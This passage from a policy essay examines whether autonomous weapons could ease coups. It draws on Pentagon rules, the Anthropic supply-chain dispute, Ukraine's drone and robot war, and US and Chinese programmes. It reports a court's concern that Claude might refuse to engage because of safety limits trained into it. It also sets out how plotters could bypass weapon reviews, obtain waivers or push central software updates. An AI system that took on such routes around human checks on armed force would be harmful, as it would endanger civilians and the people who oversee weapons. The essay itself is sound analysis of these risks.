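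When negotiations failed, Hegseth used two laws to designate Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. A federal judge in California struck down one designation in August, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Military Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

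The majority mainly worried that Anthropic could enforce its contract terms by training them into the model. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the court's concern that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress meant the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company for openly building safety limits into its product.

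Anthropic's refusal was a kind of check that the directive doesn't provide, because it came from people outside the command of the president and the generals. But the government could respond by excluding the company, and such a refusal restrains an army only while no competitor will sell it an equally good product without the limits. Trump's June memorandum strengthens the government's position by directing agencies to cancel contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against his AI policy, and to ensure that no supplier can disable an AI system the military depends on. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, welcomed the court's ruling because it meant that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command".

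A supplier's veto may not make coups less likely overall. A company that can switch off an army's machines could stop a president from using them illegally, but its chief executive could use that power in a coup of his own. Trump's policy makes a company-led coup harder but removes a possible obstacle to one led by the president.

### How the rules would bind a plotter

The directive's main purpose is to prevent accidents. It repeatedly refers to the risk of an "unintended engagement", which it defines as the use of force against people or objects that "commanders or operators did not intend" to target. If a general orders his robots to fire on parliament and they do, he intended the engagement. Reviewers must consider whether outsiders could interfere with a weapon, but the directive doesn't require them to consider whether it would follow an unlawful order from its own commander. People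 who use these weapons must obey the law of war and the military's rules on using force, but someone attempting a coup has already decided to break the law.

The officials in charge of the rules may be among the plotters or owe their jobs to one. A deputy secretary of defense approved the 2023 directive, and whoever holds that post can waive its reviews. The president chooses the deputy secretary and the under secretaries and can dismiss them. A president plotting a coup could replace reluctant reviewers or obtain a waiver long before anyone recognised the danger. The rules are a bigger obstacle for officers plotting without the president, because those officers can't approve a new weapon themselves, but they could still seize weapons the department had already approved for war.

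The directive also binds only the Pentagon, not police forces or the armies of other countries. The Department of Homeland Security has many thousands of armed officers and makes its own rules on AI. A directive it issued in September 2026 contains prohibitions, but an official can waive them. A president who wanted to avoid the Pentagon's reviewers could build a robot guard under another agency.

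Even if a military fully complies with these rules, very few people might be able to refuse orders. One hand-picked person supervising dozens of vehicles can satisfy a requirement for human judgment. One operator can also satisfy it by selecting a target group, because that selection makes the whole attack semi-autonomous.

The sceptic can reply that rules make a plot harder to hide. Under the directive, the reviews involve the four senior officials and a working group with members from ten offices, including the department's lawyers and weapons testers. A plotter who wants approval for a robot soldier has to deceive or recruit many of these people, and the reviews leave documents that an inspector or a congressional committee could later demand. With a waiver, he formally needs only the official who requests it and the deputy secretary who grants it. But the engineers and testers would still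 know about the weapon, and some might wonder why it had skipped the reviews.

Rules also make it easier to refuse an order. An officer who objects on conscience may have to defend his personal opinion against his superior's. If the weapon lacks a required approval, he can point to that instead, and a colleague who dislikes politics can support him without taking a side. If Singh is right that soldiers act on what they expect one another to do, a rule that everyone knows could help them refuse together.

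This works only if officers know what the rule is and whether a weapon has been reviewed under it. The Pentagon's secrecy about its reviews makes both harder to know. Hegseth's counter-drone memo, which requires a signed explanation from the official who refuses, also shows how records could be misused. A record of who refused would help an investigator, but it would also help a leader looking for people to dismiss.

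### Policy, statute and treaty

Some rules are much easier to remove than others. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review of the Pentagon's AI projects, told KJZZ that the department's six tenets for responsible AI are only "a memo" and not a department instruction. A directive is more binding because it applies to everyone in the department, but the department's leaders can rewrite it. Only Congress can repeal a statute. A president can veto a bill that repeals or replaces a safeguard, but can't remove the safeguard alone.

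On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would turn much of the directive into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would keep the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and legally require the existing reviews. Autonomous weapons would also have to let people supervise them and intervene or stop them, and would have to record the data and logic they used to select targets. The department would have to track failures and near misses.

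Read literally, the supervision requirement is stricter than the directive, which allows weapons to operate unsupervised. The targeting records could help investigators establish who ordered an attack. But the bill wouldn't stop autonomy from spreading, and the committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of it. It might still be legal for one person to supervise many machines. The bill was not yet final in the autumn, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

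When Congress doesn't act, officials can often do much of what they want with their existing powers. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November from the officials planning a new command for autonomous warfare. They want legislation to give the command special powers, but they noted that without new legislation the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". He can delegate only the powers he has, so a statute that clearly forbade fielding an unreviewed weapon would limit him in a way that his own department's directive doesn't.

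An international treaty would be harder still for one government to change. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and the UN's New Agenda for Peace set 2026 as the target for a binding agreement. Governments have been discussing these weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons in war. In 2025 their expert group was still working on draft text, including definitions, and by late July 2026 the talks had not met their main goals, according to Just Security. Even a successful treaty might not cover a coup, because the convention doesn't apply to riots and other internal disturbances.

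Any law also depends on someone to enforce it, and courts can be slow. In the Anthropic case, Hegseth made his designation in March, and the appeals court ruled on it in late September. A military coup would be over long before a court could rule. But an executive coup can take years, which gives courts time to rule on a missing review or an illegal waiver while the leader still needs officials, soldiers and suppliers who care what a court has decided.

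## How war and cheap drones shorten adoption

A sceptic who relies on slow adoption has to assume that it will stay slow, and the war in Ukraine is the best evidence that it can speed up. Since February 2022, both armies have had strong reasons to adopt whatever works, and they have put new weapons into service in far less than the eleven years that big American programmes take on average. But after almost five years of war, humans still pilot nearly all of their drones.

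### What the war changed at each step

Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years on average to test and approve an uncrewed system. It has since done so in as little as two weeks, according to Steckler. Officials accept less thorough trials because a delay can lead to deaths and lost territory, and a bad drone usually costs less than $1,000.

Units at the front also choose much of their own equipment, ordering directly from Ukrainian manufacturers through a digital system. In the first part of 2026, the defence ministry used this system to send them more than 181,000 drones, ground robots and jamming devices. News Anyway's *Ukraine Ground Robots Build Operational Endurance as Mission Count Surges* (2026) puts the cost at about $330 million, or roughly $1,800 per item. A Ukrainian brigade can pick the drone it wants for next month instead of receiving a weapon that officials specified a decade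 earlier, as American units often do.

If a drone works, the brigade orders more. "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it," one soldier told Steckler. The US Army, by contrast, kept its Shadow programme going for years after crews began leaving the drones at home. American companies whose products failed early in the war have learned from this feedback. Firms owned by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, tested their drones at the front and now make models that have flown thousands of missions there.

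The war didn't remove all resistance. Olena Kryzhanivska, a defence analyst, told Steckler that senior Ukrainians at first dismissed first-person-view drones, and later fibre-optic ones, because they seemed low-tech. They relented only after Russia had gained an early advantage. In Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field testing deadly next gen AI drone*, a Ukrainian major general complains that rounds of procurement are slowing his side's response to new Russian drones. "We are fighting inertia," he wrote. His complaint fits Steckler's view that even a total war would lower most but not all barriers.

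Trial and error at the front also works better for some machines than others. A unit can find out in a day that a drone loses its signal, but it might not notice for months that a robot shoots the wrong person once in a thousand decisions. Steckler thinks the Ukrainian approach works for cheap drones with human operators, and that armies will tolerate fewer failures from fully autonomous ones.

### Many drones, much less autonomy

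According to Steckler, Ukraine makes hundreds of thousands of drones a month and, as of October 2025, was using roughly 9,000 a day. On the night of 15 November 2026 it launched 1,336 drones at 16 Russian regions, breaking a record it had set less than three weeks earlier, according to Gândul's *Cel mai mare bombardament lansat de Ucraina asupra Rusiei* (2026). Drones cause an estimated 70 percent of Russian casualties, according to *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

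These figures show how fast drones have spread, but not how many can operate without a pilot. Breaking Defense (2025) reported in March that only about 0.5 percent of the drones Ukraine bought had AI guidance. CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar estimated that Ukraine wanted to raise this to at least half within the year, or about a million drones. Steckler found in August 2026 that many first-person-view drones had some AI, but gave no percentage.

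Much of this AI is used for terminal guidance. Once the pilot has locked onto a target, software follows it in the camera image and steers the drone for the last 100 to 1,000 metres, so the weapon is only semi-autonomous. The Fourth Law, the Ukrainian company whose head called swarming overstated, sells a guidance module for $300.

AI-enabled navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The size of the gain is uncertain, because CSIS's figure of three- to fourfold is right if the starting rate was 20 percent, but the gain would be seven- to eightfold if it was 10 percent. The strikes are also not very precise, since Ukrainian forces expect the drone to land within a "reasonable radius" and not on a particular part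 of the target.

Even so, the module lowers the cost of each success. If a drone costs $500 and succeeds 15 percent of the time, a pilot needs almost seven drones per success, at a cost of about $3,300. A $300 module that raises the success rate to 75 percent reduces this to 1.3 drones and about $1,070.

The pilot also flies one or two missions per success instead of seven. An army at war will use the time saved to attack more targets, which may help explain why Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 while guidance modules were spreading. Steckler attributes this to humans still outperforming the available autonomous systems. A coup plotter with a short list of targets could use the time saved to manage with fewer pilots.

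Terminal guidance also makes pilots easier to replace. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* gives the training time for the new AI drones as 30 minutes, compared with about three months for an ordinary pilot. That is surely too short to learn how to plan a mission under fire. But if a skilled pilot refuses an order, his commander may struggle to find another, while he could teach a loyal follower to use a self-guiding drone that afternoon. The human check can therefore weaken even if every drone still has a pilot.

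Fibre-optic control avoids jamming without autonomy, which removes one of the main military reasons for letting a drone fly itself. A fibre-optic drone from the Ukrainian company SkyFall won the first round of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance competition with 99.3 points out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up.

Swarms would do the most to reduce the number of pilots, but Steckler reports that they are vulnerable to jamming and still operate under at least one pilot's control. VPK.name's *Роям «Гераней» с ИИ-алгоритмами удавалось «перегрузить» украинскую ПВО на 400%* reports, however, that in February 2026 a Russian Defence Ministry journal described autonomous swarms of 20 to 30 Geran-2 attack drones that divided scouting, acting as decoys and striking among themselves. The journal said they had overloaded Ukrainian air defences by 300 to 400 percent. It has an obvious interest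 in saying so, and its claim should count for little without independent evidence.

### Ground robots

Ground robots are more relevant to a coup than flying bombs, because a robot can stay in one place and block a door. Ukrainian forces began experimenting with wheeled and tracked robots after drones had made the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles, which was the case by late 2023 according to Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*. Use grew very quickly from there:

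| Month | Ground-robot missions |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | more than 2,900 |
| January 2026 | more than 7,500 |
| March 2026 | more than 9,000 |
| August 2026 | more than 25,000 |

The figures up to March come from Ukraine's defence ministry, as reported by News Anyway, and the August figure comes from UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. Ukraine contracted 25,000 robots in the first half of 2026, twice as many as in all of 2025, and President Zelenskyy wants 50,000 built by the end of the year. The robots went from experiments to routine use in roughly three years. The full adoption lag is longer, because armies could steer vehicles by radio long before 2023, but three years is still far too short to support a sceptic whose argument depends on adoption taking decades.

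Most of the robots carry supplies. Farr (2026) reports in *Ground Robots Are a Logistics Revolution First and a Combat One Second* that in the units that use them most, about 19 of every 20 tasks are deliveries or evacuations of the wounded. If that ratio held everywhere, August's 25,000 missions would include about 1,250 combat missions.

The other 23,750 are also relevant to coups, since a plotter who has automated the shooting still depends on his supply workers. Mykhailo Fedorov, as defence minister, set a goal of having robots do all front-line logistics. Supply would still depend on humans, because the robots have operators, but a company commander told News Anyway that the robots let fewer soldiers do the same work, though he didn't say how many fewer.

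The combat missions are closer to what a plotter would want. In late 2025 a single remote-controlled robot with a machine gun reportedly held a position for 45 days, though it needed maintenance and ammunition every 48 hours. In April 2026 Zelenskyy announced that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without infantry. The next month, National Guard troops near Kupiansk cleared a fortified position in the same way. Several Russian soldiers have also reportedly surrendered to ground robots, so a machine can sometimes take control of people without killing them.

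In November, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reported a larger attack, which Russian drones defeated. Axe expects the loss to matter little because Ukraine is building tens of thousands of robots and the next 28 might get through.

"Zero soldiers" in such a headline means that no infantry went with the robots, not that nobody operated them.

### Attacks without a pilot

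In March 2025, Bondar told Nover that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield in Ukraine (*In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). A few months later, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* described only limited AI functions, such as navigation and target locking, as steps toward fully AI-powered drones.

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Operators had sent it towards a particular petrol station, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Onboard software, trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks, then selected the point to hit. The drone struck an apartment building on its approach and detonated near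 people sheltering below.

The evidence that nobody was flying the drone is fairly good. It came in a group of about six, none of which emitted radio signals. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drones had no remote-control antennas, and that investigators found terrain images and a list of target types in the unencrypted computer module. All of this comes from the Ukrainian side and from experts who examined the wreckage. Bondar called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians with fully autonomous targeting.

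It is less clear whether this drone was an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. Humans chose the petrol station, and the drone chose a tank within it. An official could call the drone semi-autonomous by arguing that the tanks at one station are a "specific target group" that an operator selected. He might make a similar argument about a crowd in a square.

The July strike was probably not the first autonomous killing of the war. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. Around the time of the strike, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister said both sides were in the early stages of testing autonomous target selection in combat, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*.

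By December Russia was using such drones more often. Rob Lee, a military analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, said that Russia was attacking Zaporizhzhia with AI-equipped Molniyas and Kyiv with AI-equipped Gerans, and wanted to put AI into more of its long-range weapons in 2027 (UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026)). He said in OBOZ.UA's *Росія все частіше застосовує проти України ударні дрони з ШІ* that some of the drones are fully autonomous and others combine remote and automatic control. He added that the software produces many false positives and that nobody should use it without a human.

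Russia has sent these drones into two large cities, where false alarms do the most harm, even though the drones still make many errors. Poor reliability delays adoption only if the people in charge care about the mistakes, and Russian commanders apparently don't. A coup plotter might not care either, but exploding drones couldn't occupy any part of a capital, even if they could terrorise it.

### Adding autonomy to machines already in service

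The continued use of human pilots supports the sceptic's argument. If two armies fighting for such high stakes haven't replaced them in nearly five years, a peacetime army probably won't do so in the next five years.

Slow adoption is less reassuring over the longer term, because remotely operated machines make autonomous ones easier to adopt. An army that fields tens of thousands of ground robots has already found the factories, written the manuals and trained the mechanics. Those steps account for much of the adoption lag. The army would then mainly need better software, and perhaps a new computer, to make the robots autonomous. Versions of the Nvidia module in the Zaporizhzhia drone start at $249.

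The Ukrainian company DevDroid makes remotely controlled machine guns that use AI to detect and track people. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, a company representative says the guns have no automatic shooting option because of concerns about friendly fire. "We can enable it," he adds, but the company wants more experience first to learn when it would be safe. A coup plotter with access to the software might enable automatic shooting without waiting for that experience.

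Conversion won't always be so simple. Crossing rubble and deciding which people are enemies is much harder than steering a drone into a tank that a pilot has picked, and small onboard computers still struggle with that kind of judgment. Steckler notes that Ukrainian engineers spend hours making new AI software work with each kind of drone. But these obstacles are mostly technical, and the sceptical argument was supposed to hold even if AI improved quickly.

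### The 2026 war with Iran

The United States has also fielded some systems quickly. SpektreWorks, which may have as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract for the LUCAS attack drone in summer 2025, and American forces were flying it in combat against Iran less than a year later. Steckler thinks this shows the value of small, specialised firms.

LUCAS is a copy of the Iranian Shahed, which Russia has used in huge numbers, so its designers started from something that already worked. Steckler says it is unclear whether the company can scale up. The case shows a short time from contract to first use, but it doesn't show wide use. It is still a problem for the sceptic, because the contract came months before the 2026 war, so the Pentagon bought the drone quickly without a major war to hurry it.

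The Pentagon began developing the Maven Smart System, the targeting software that now includes Claude, in 2017, but the system did not support a campaign on this scale until the Iran war. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. That is far below the system's reported capacity of 5,000 a day, so the supply of targets probably did not limit the bombing. Aircraft, munitions and human approval are more likely limits.

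Humans still approved the strikes, but 340 a day averages about one every four minutes, which may leave little time to question each one. An airstrike on a school in Minab killed more than 175 children and teachers and is under formal investigation. Steckler mentions the school strike when discussing commanders' duty to follow the law of war, but does not say whether Maven was involved.

Maven supports the point about upgrading existing systems, because adding Claude increased its capacity without a new weapon or headquarters. But Steckler thinks Maven made American airstrikes faster and more numerous without changing how the United States fights.

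### Conditions that other countries may lack

Ukraine adopted drones this quickly because it might not have survived otherwise. The United States usually fights far from home, and its generals don't expect slow drone adoption to lead to an invasion. If the Iran war is a guide, a distant war speeds up some software and a few purchases but leaves most units unchanged.

Ukraine's costs are also hard to match, because its factories pay far lower wages than American ones and can use cheap Chinese parts. A war between the United States and China could even slow part of American adoption, because the Pentagon would want millions of drones just as it lost its remaining supply of Chinese batteries and motors. Steckler warns that substitutes on that scale don't yet exist.

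These limits apply mainly to the United States. Chinese companies make more than 80 percent of the world's commercial drones, so China would have far less trouble finding parts and factories. A poorer country with a history of coups may have low wages and no ban on Chinese components. It would probably lack Ukraine's engineers and constant feedback from the front, but it could buy designs that others had tested. The United States has also drawn on foreign designs. It copied an Iranian drone, and a Ukrainian drone won one of its contests.

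Adopting weapons quickly without feedback from combat can be dangerous. The US military rushed the M-16 rifle into service in Vietnam, and marines had to fight with a weapon that often failed. A peacetime government that copied Ukraine's two-week approvals would have no combat results to use in deciding which machines to drop.

### Drones from the front in a capital

A plotter in a country at war would find plenty of drones, but most would be at the front. In Ukraine, for example, the front near Kupiansk is roughly 500 kilometres from Kyiv. Small drones can't fly that far, so the plotter would need lorries and drivers to move them, and an explanation for leaving a gap in the line. Other officers might regard that as helping the enemy, which would make it harder to persuade them that the coup had already won.

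A coup plotter would not need many robots, however. Two hundred would be less than 1 percent of the 25,000 that Ukraine contracted in half a year. If he diverted them from a factory or a training centre, no front-line commander would miss them. A ministry that approves new systems in two weeks and lets brigades place their own orders might not notice at first either.

A coup leader's opponents would have access to the same cheap drones. Russian drones stopped 28 armed robots in November, and a loyal unit with a few dozen pilots might do the same to a column in the capital. Defenders in Kyiv have spent years learning to stop drones. Zaporizhzhia has about 240 miles of anti-drone netting, and its defenders have put plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. But a capital that has never been at war has none of these defenses, so drones could be more dangerous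 in a peaceful country that imported them than in the country that developed them.

Control over the drones depends on how a country buys and assigns them. In Ukraine it is spread across many brigades and manufacturers, so a president would find it hard to take control of all the drones at once, but a single ambitious commander could build up an arsenal of his own. Some of the experience with drones is also outside the army. The National Guard, whose troops cleared the position near Kupiansk, is under the interior ministry and keeps public order in the cities as well as fighting at the front.

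The United States is moving towards central control. According to The Straits Times, the Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 will be led by a four-star officer and will build and provide autonomous systems for the whole military. If the command only supplies these systems, other commanders will decide how to use them, and a plotter would need their cooperation too. But if it also controls the software updates, a few people at its headquarters could change how machines behave in units whose officers know nothing about the plot.

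## Rivalry between states and orders to adopt faster

Ukraine adopted drones quickly because an enemy was invading it. According to the racing argument, a country at peace can also hurry, out of fear that a rival will pull ahead. Each government might prefer to test its weapons properly and keep people in charge of them. But if it expects its rival to cut back on testing and oversight, it does the same, and both end up with less of each than either would have chosen alone. Davidson and colleagues rely on this argument when they predict that competition will make armies less cautious about full automation.

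### When hurrying pays

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Two governments each decide whether to test carefully or hurry. A government that hurries loses 3 points to accidents and wasted money. If only one hurries, it gains an advantage worth 2 points and the careful government loses 6. The table gives one government's score.

| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
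| Be careful | 0 | −6 |
| Hurry | −1 | −3 |

If each government knew the other was being careful, neither would hurry. But if a government thinks the chance that its rival is hurrying is *p*, its average payoff is −6*p* from being careful and −1 − 2*p* from hurrying, so hurrying is better whenever *p* is above one in four. Two governments that both prefer caution can therefore end up racing because each is somewhat unsure whether the other will be careful.

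If a state lost only 2 points by being left behind, instead of 6, hurrying would always score one point lower than not hurrying. The argument therefore holds only if autonomy gives a large military advantage, or if leaders at least believe it does. It also depends on what rivals can learn about each other's progress, and on whether leaders can make their own armed forces comply.

Some systems offer a clear advantage. Guidance modules help more drones reach their targets, and Maven processes far more targets than analysts could alone, but no army has yet shown that replacing its infantry with machines wins battles. Scharre told Rodriguez that the pressure to automate comes largely from speed. He quoted Bob Work, a former deputy defense secretary, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors used "Terminators" that made bad decisions faster. Scharre compared this to stock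 trading, where firms automated to keep up with one another. Speed matters greatly in missile defence, but a machine guarding a ministry doesn't need to react in milliseconds. Armies competing on speed might therefore automate air defence long before the jobs that matter most in a coup.

A government can count a rival's ships and tanks, but Scharre doubts that it can tell without fighting whose swarming software is better. In the example, this uncertainty keeps *p* from falling to zero, so secrecy probably makes a race more likely. Secrecy can also help a general who dislikes autonomy, because he can claim that the rival's machines don't work.

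Scharre thinks the United States and China are competing over whose military can work out how to use AI. He rejects the idea that they are in an arms race over AI spending, because AI accounts for only about 1 percent of the American defence budget. If he is right, a president who fears China can increase AI spending quickly and still wait years for units that fight well with the technology.

His figure dates from October 2025. The administration has since requested $102.5 billion for autonomous systems and other new technology in fiscal 2027, about 7 percent of its defence request, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That category is broader than AI, and Congress seems unlikely to provide most of the money.

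### The American orders of 2026

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, to become an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War 2026). He emphasized the racing argument, writing that "Military AI is going to be a race for the foreseeable future" and that officials should weigh risks as if the country were at war. His strategy memo was one of three on AI that day, and he followed them with a speech on 12 January, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

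Hegseth named test and evaluation among the "blockers" he wanted to eliminate. In remarks reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks". His strategy set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board with authority to waive requirements that don't come from statute. Read broadly, that authority could cover the reviews in Directive 3000.09, though the directive gives the deputy secretary the power to waive them. If Congress wrote those reviews into law, as the Senate committee proposes, the board could not waive them.

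The strategy also launched seven projects. In one, Swarm Forge, elite units and technology companies look for new ways to fight with AI. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for running battles, from campaign planning to strikes. If those agents work, they could reduce the number of headquarters staff who might refuse orders or leak plans, years before robots replace infantry. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano see the Pentagon's wider adoption of commercial language models as a shift in "decision-making authority".

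Over the summer Hegseth put the department's drone and autonomy programmes under a single office for unmanned systems, which reports to the deputy secretary, Steven Feinberg. On 30 September he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command and Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to prepare for it (Military Times, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026). Owen West, who headed the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL, lead the project. Hegseth wants soldiers, engineers and companies to develop weapons together in short cycles and test them in exercises and sometimes in combat. He also ordered new career paths for specialists in autonomous warfare (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

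A day after the announcement, the acting Army secretary, Adam Telle, ordered an Army command for autonomous systems and a single office to buy the most important ones. Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026) lists what he wants the Army to prioritise buying and fielding by fiscal 2028:

- artillery, rockets and missiles
- combat vehicles
- boats that carry supplies
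- machines that clear minefields and other obstacles
- systems for scouting and finding targets
- drones and robots that work alongside crewed vehicles and aircraft

Of these items, an autonomous combat vehicle is the closest to what a coup plotter would want, because it could block a street. Telle gave the Army two years, until fiscal 2028 ends on 30 September 2028. Replicator's managers had about as long to field simpler machines and almost certainly missed their target.

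West and Strasiser added nearer deadlines in a memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained.

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the forces and direct the services on robotics careers |
| 31 December 2026 | Consult Congress about the command's special powers |
| 7 January 2027 | Send the president a choice of commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

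Initial operational capability means the command can begin its work. A headquarters could reach it with a staff and some assigned units, even if it had no robot battalions.

Vincent reports that the command needs a new statute, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig argues in the National Law Review that the president can create it under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days. The firm cites Trump's re-establishment of Space Command in 2019, which makes its reading more convincing. But Hegseth also wants the command to have its own budget and authority to buy equipment. Military Times reports that those powers require an act of Congress, like the one that gave Special Operations Command a similar arrangement in 1987. Without Congress, Hegseth could probably still have a headquarters by October 2027, but it would be weaker than the one he announced.

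### What Congress has provided

The Senate Armed Services Committee had proposed something similar in June. Its draft defence bill would authorise a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget line, but with less power to buy equipment than Hegseth wants. People in both parties seem to support faster adoption because of rivalry between states, since the same bill combines the new command with human-judgment rules that leading Democrats wrote. The bill would also require the Pentagon's testing office to test autonomous weapons against adversaries who adapt. The administration asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds the same year, according to the Arms Control Association.

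The bill has stalled. In July the House passed its own version, which omits the robotics command, by 216 votes to 212. Senators voted 50 to 46 in favor of debating their draft, but that was too few votes to proceed. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) explains that both bills expire on 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers after winning the November elections. In late November the committees' leaders were still negotiating a compromise.

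Money is the larger obstacle. The administration put $53.6 billion for drones into a separate $350 billion package that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The House's budget plan allows only $60 billion for the defence part of such a package, and Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported after Thanksgiving that Republicans expected the full request to fail. In the ordinary budget, Senate appropriators offered $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including $3 billion more for the Pentagon's autonomy group. That is far less than the $53.6 billion requested, though the two figures don't cover exactly the same categories.

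A stopgap law running to 11 December holds the Pentagon to last year's funding and bars most new programmes. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) warns that another stopgap could last the whole year. The Senate Appropriations Committee complains in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* about the "lagging pace" of buying new technology and argues that one-off sums won't fix it. These delays support the sceptic because they affect even a government that badly wants to move fast. But they would barely hinder a small purchase, such as a few hundred robots for a guard unit.

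### China's programme

Hegseth also justifies the new command by pointing to a rival. In October, without naming China, he said a near-equal competitor was carrying out perhaps the largest military build-up in history, according to TRT Haber's *ABD Savunma Bakanı Hegseth*.

China's government has expressed interest in military AI for years. Its 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon, and in September 2025 the army paraded uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and submarines through Beijing. The parade did not show whether these machines can operate without people.

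*Robot dogs and AI drone swarms*, a Reuters investigation from October 2025, examined research papers, patents and procurement records. It found that Chinese institutions were working on robot dogs that scout in packs and drones that track targets with little human help. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had shown a troop-support vehicle that used an AI model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Reuters could not establish which of the products described in the records had been built.

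China can also draw on a large civilian industry. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied more than 2,800 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024. State-owned arms companies and military institutes were the leading suppliers, but many private companies and civilian universities also won contracts. That gives the army more sources of new technology, though many steps remain between awarding a contract and a unit using the product.

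China's obstacles resemble the American ones. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews dozens of articles by Chinese defence experts, who worried about poor data, vulnerable communications, inadequate sensors and the difficulty of testing AI. These experts, like American ones, may exaggerate to win funding. Still, their complaints suggest that much of the delay comes from the technology and would remain even if a government faced no hostile legislature.

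China's army has not fought a large war since 1979, so it lacks the feedback that made Ukraine's trial and error work. China's leaders have removed many senior officers for corruption, including Li Shangfu, a former defence minister who had earlier run weapons procurement. These removals could slow procurement by making officials afraid to approve contracts, or speed it up by making officers afraid to resist orders.

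The purges also matter for coups, because a leader who distrusts his generals has a reason to want machines that obey him directly, whatever the Americans are doing. But he may hesitate to give any general command of them. The public evidence shows a serious Chinese programme but no force that could replace soldiers in large numbers. American planners can't rule out hidden capabilities, and in a race that may be enough to keep them hurrying.

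### From orders to use

Orders from the top can put equipment into units quickly. The Pentagon's leaders told the US Army to give its divisions "launched effects", small drones that troops launch from aircraft, vehicles or the ground. Deliveries began in early 2026, and by late November nearly 1,500 had reached 11 divisions and three task forces, according to Defense Daily. That is a little over 100 per formation. But some units left their Shadow drones at home, and delivery figures don't show whether units train with the new drones or leave them in storage.

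In his January strategy, Hegseth also ordered officials to track how often people use AI systems and how much the systems help, and to base future funding mainly on the results. Exercises without meaningful use of AI and autonomy may lose funding. These rules give commanders a reason to try the systems, but also to record use that achieves little. A usage target could encourage inflated success stories like those that kept the Shadow programme going.

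West and Strasiser seem aware of the danger. In an October letter described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, they promised that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper" and that results in exercises and combat would determine which ones are kept. If they keep this promise, some systems will fail, and adoption may slow for good reasons.

Repeated reorganisation makes the work harder to finish. In September 2025 the Pentagon moved what remained of Replicator to a new group under Special Operations Command and gave it less than two years to deliver, according to Newsmax's *New Unit to Speed Pentagon's AI Weapons Effort* (2025). Within a year, the unmanned-systems office had taken over that group, and the planned command would change the arrangement again in 2027. The Army closed its Futures Command in October 2025 and ordered a new command,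 also with "Futures" in its name, a year later. But the effort is unlikely to end when one official leaves, because two administrations that agree on little have both kept pushing for more drones.

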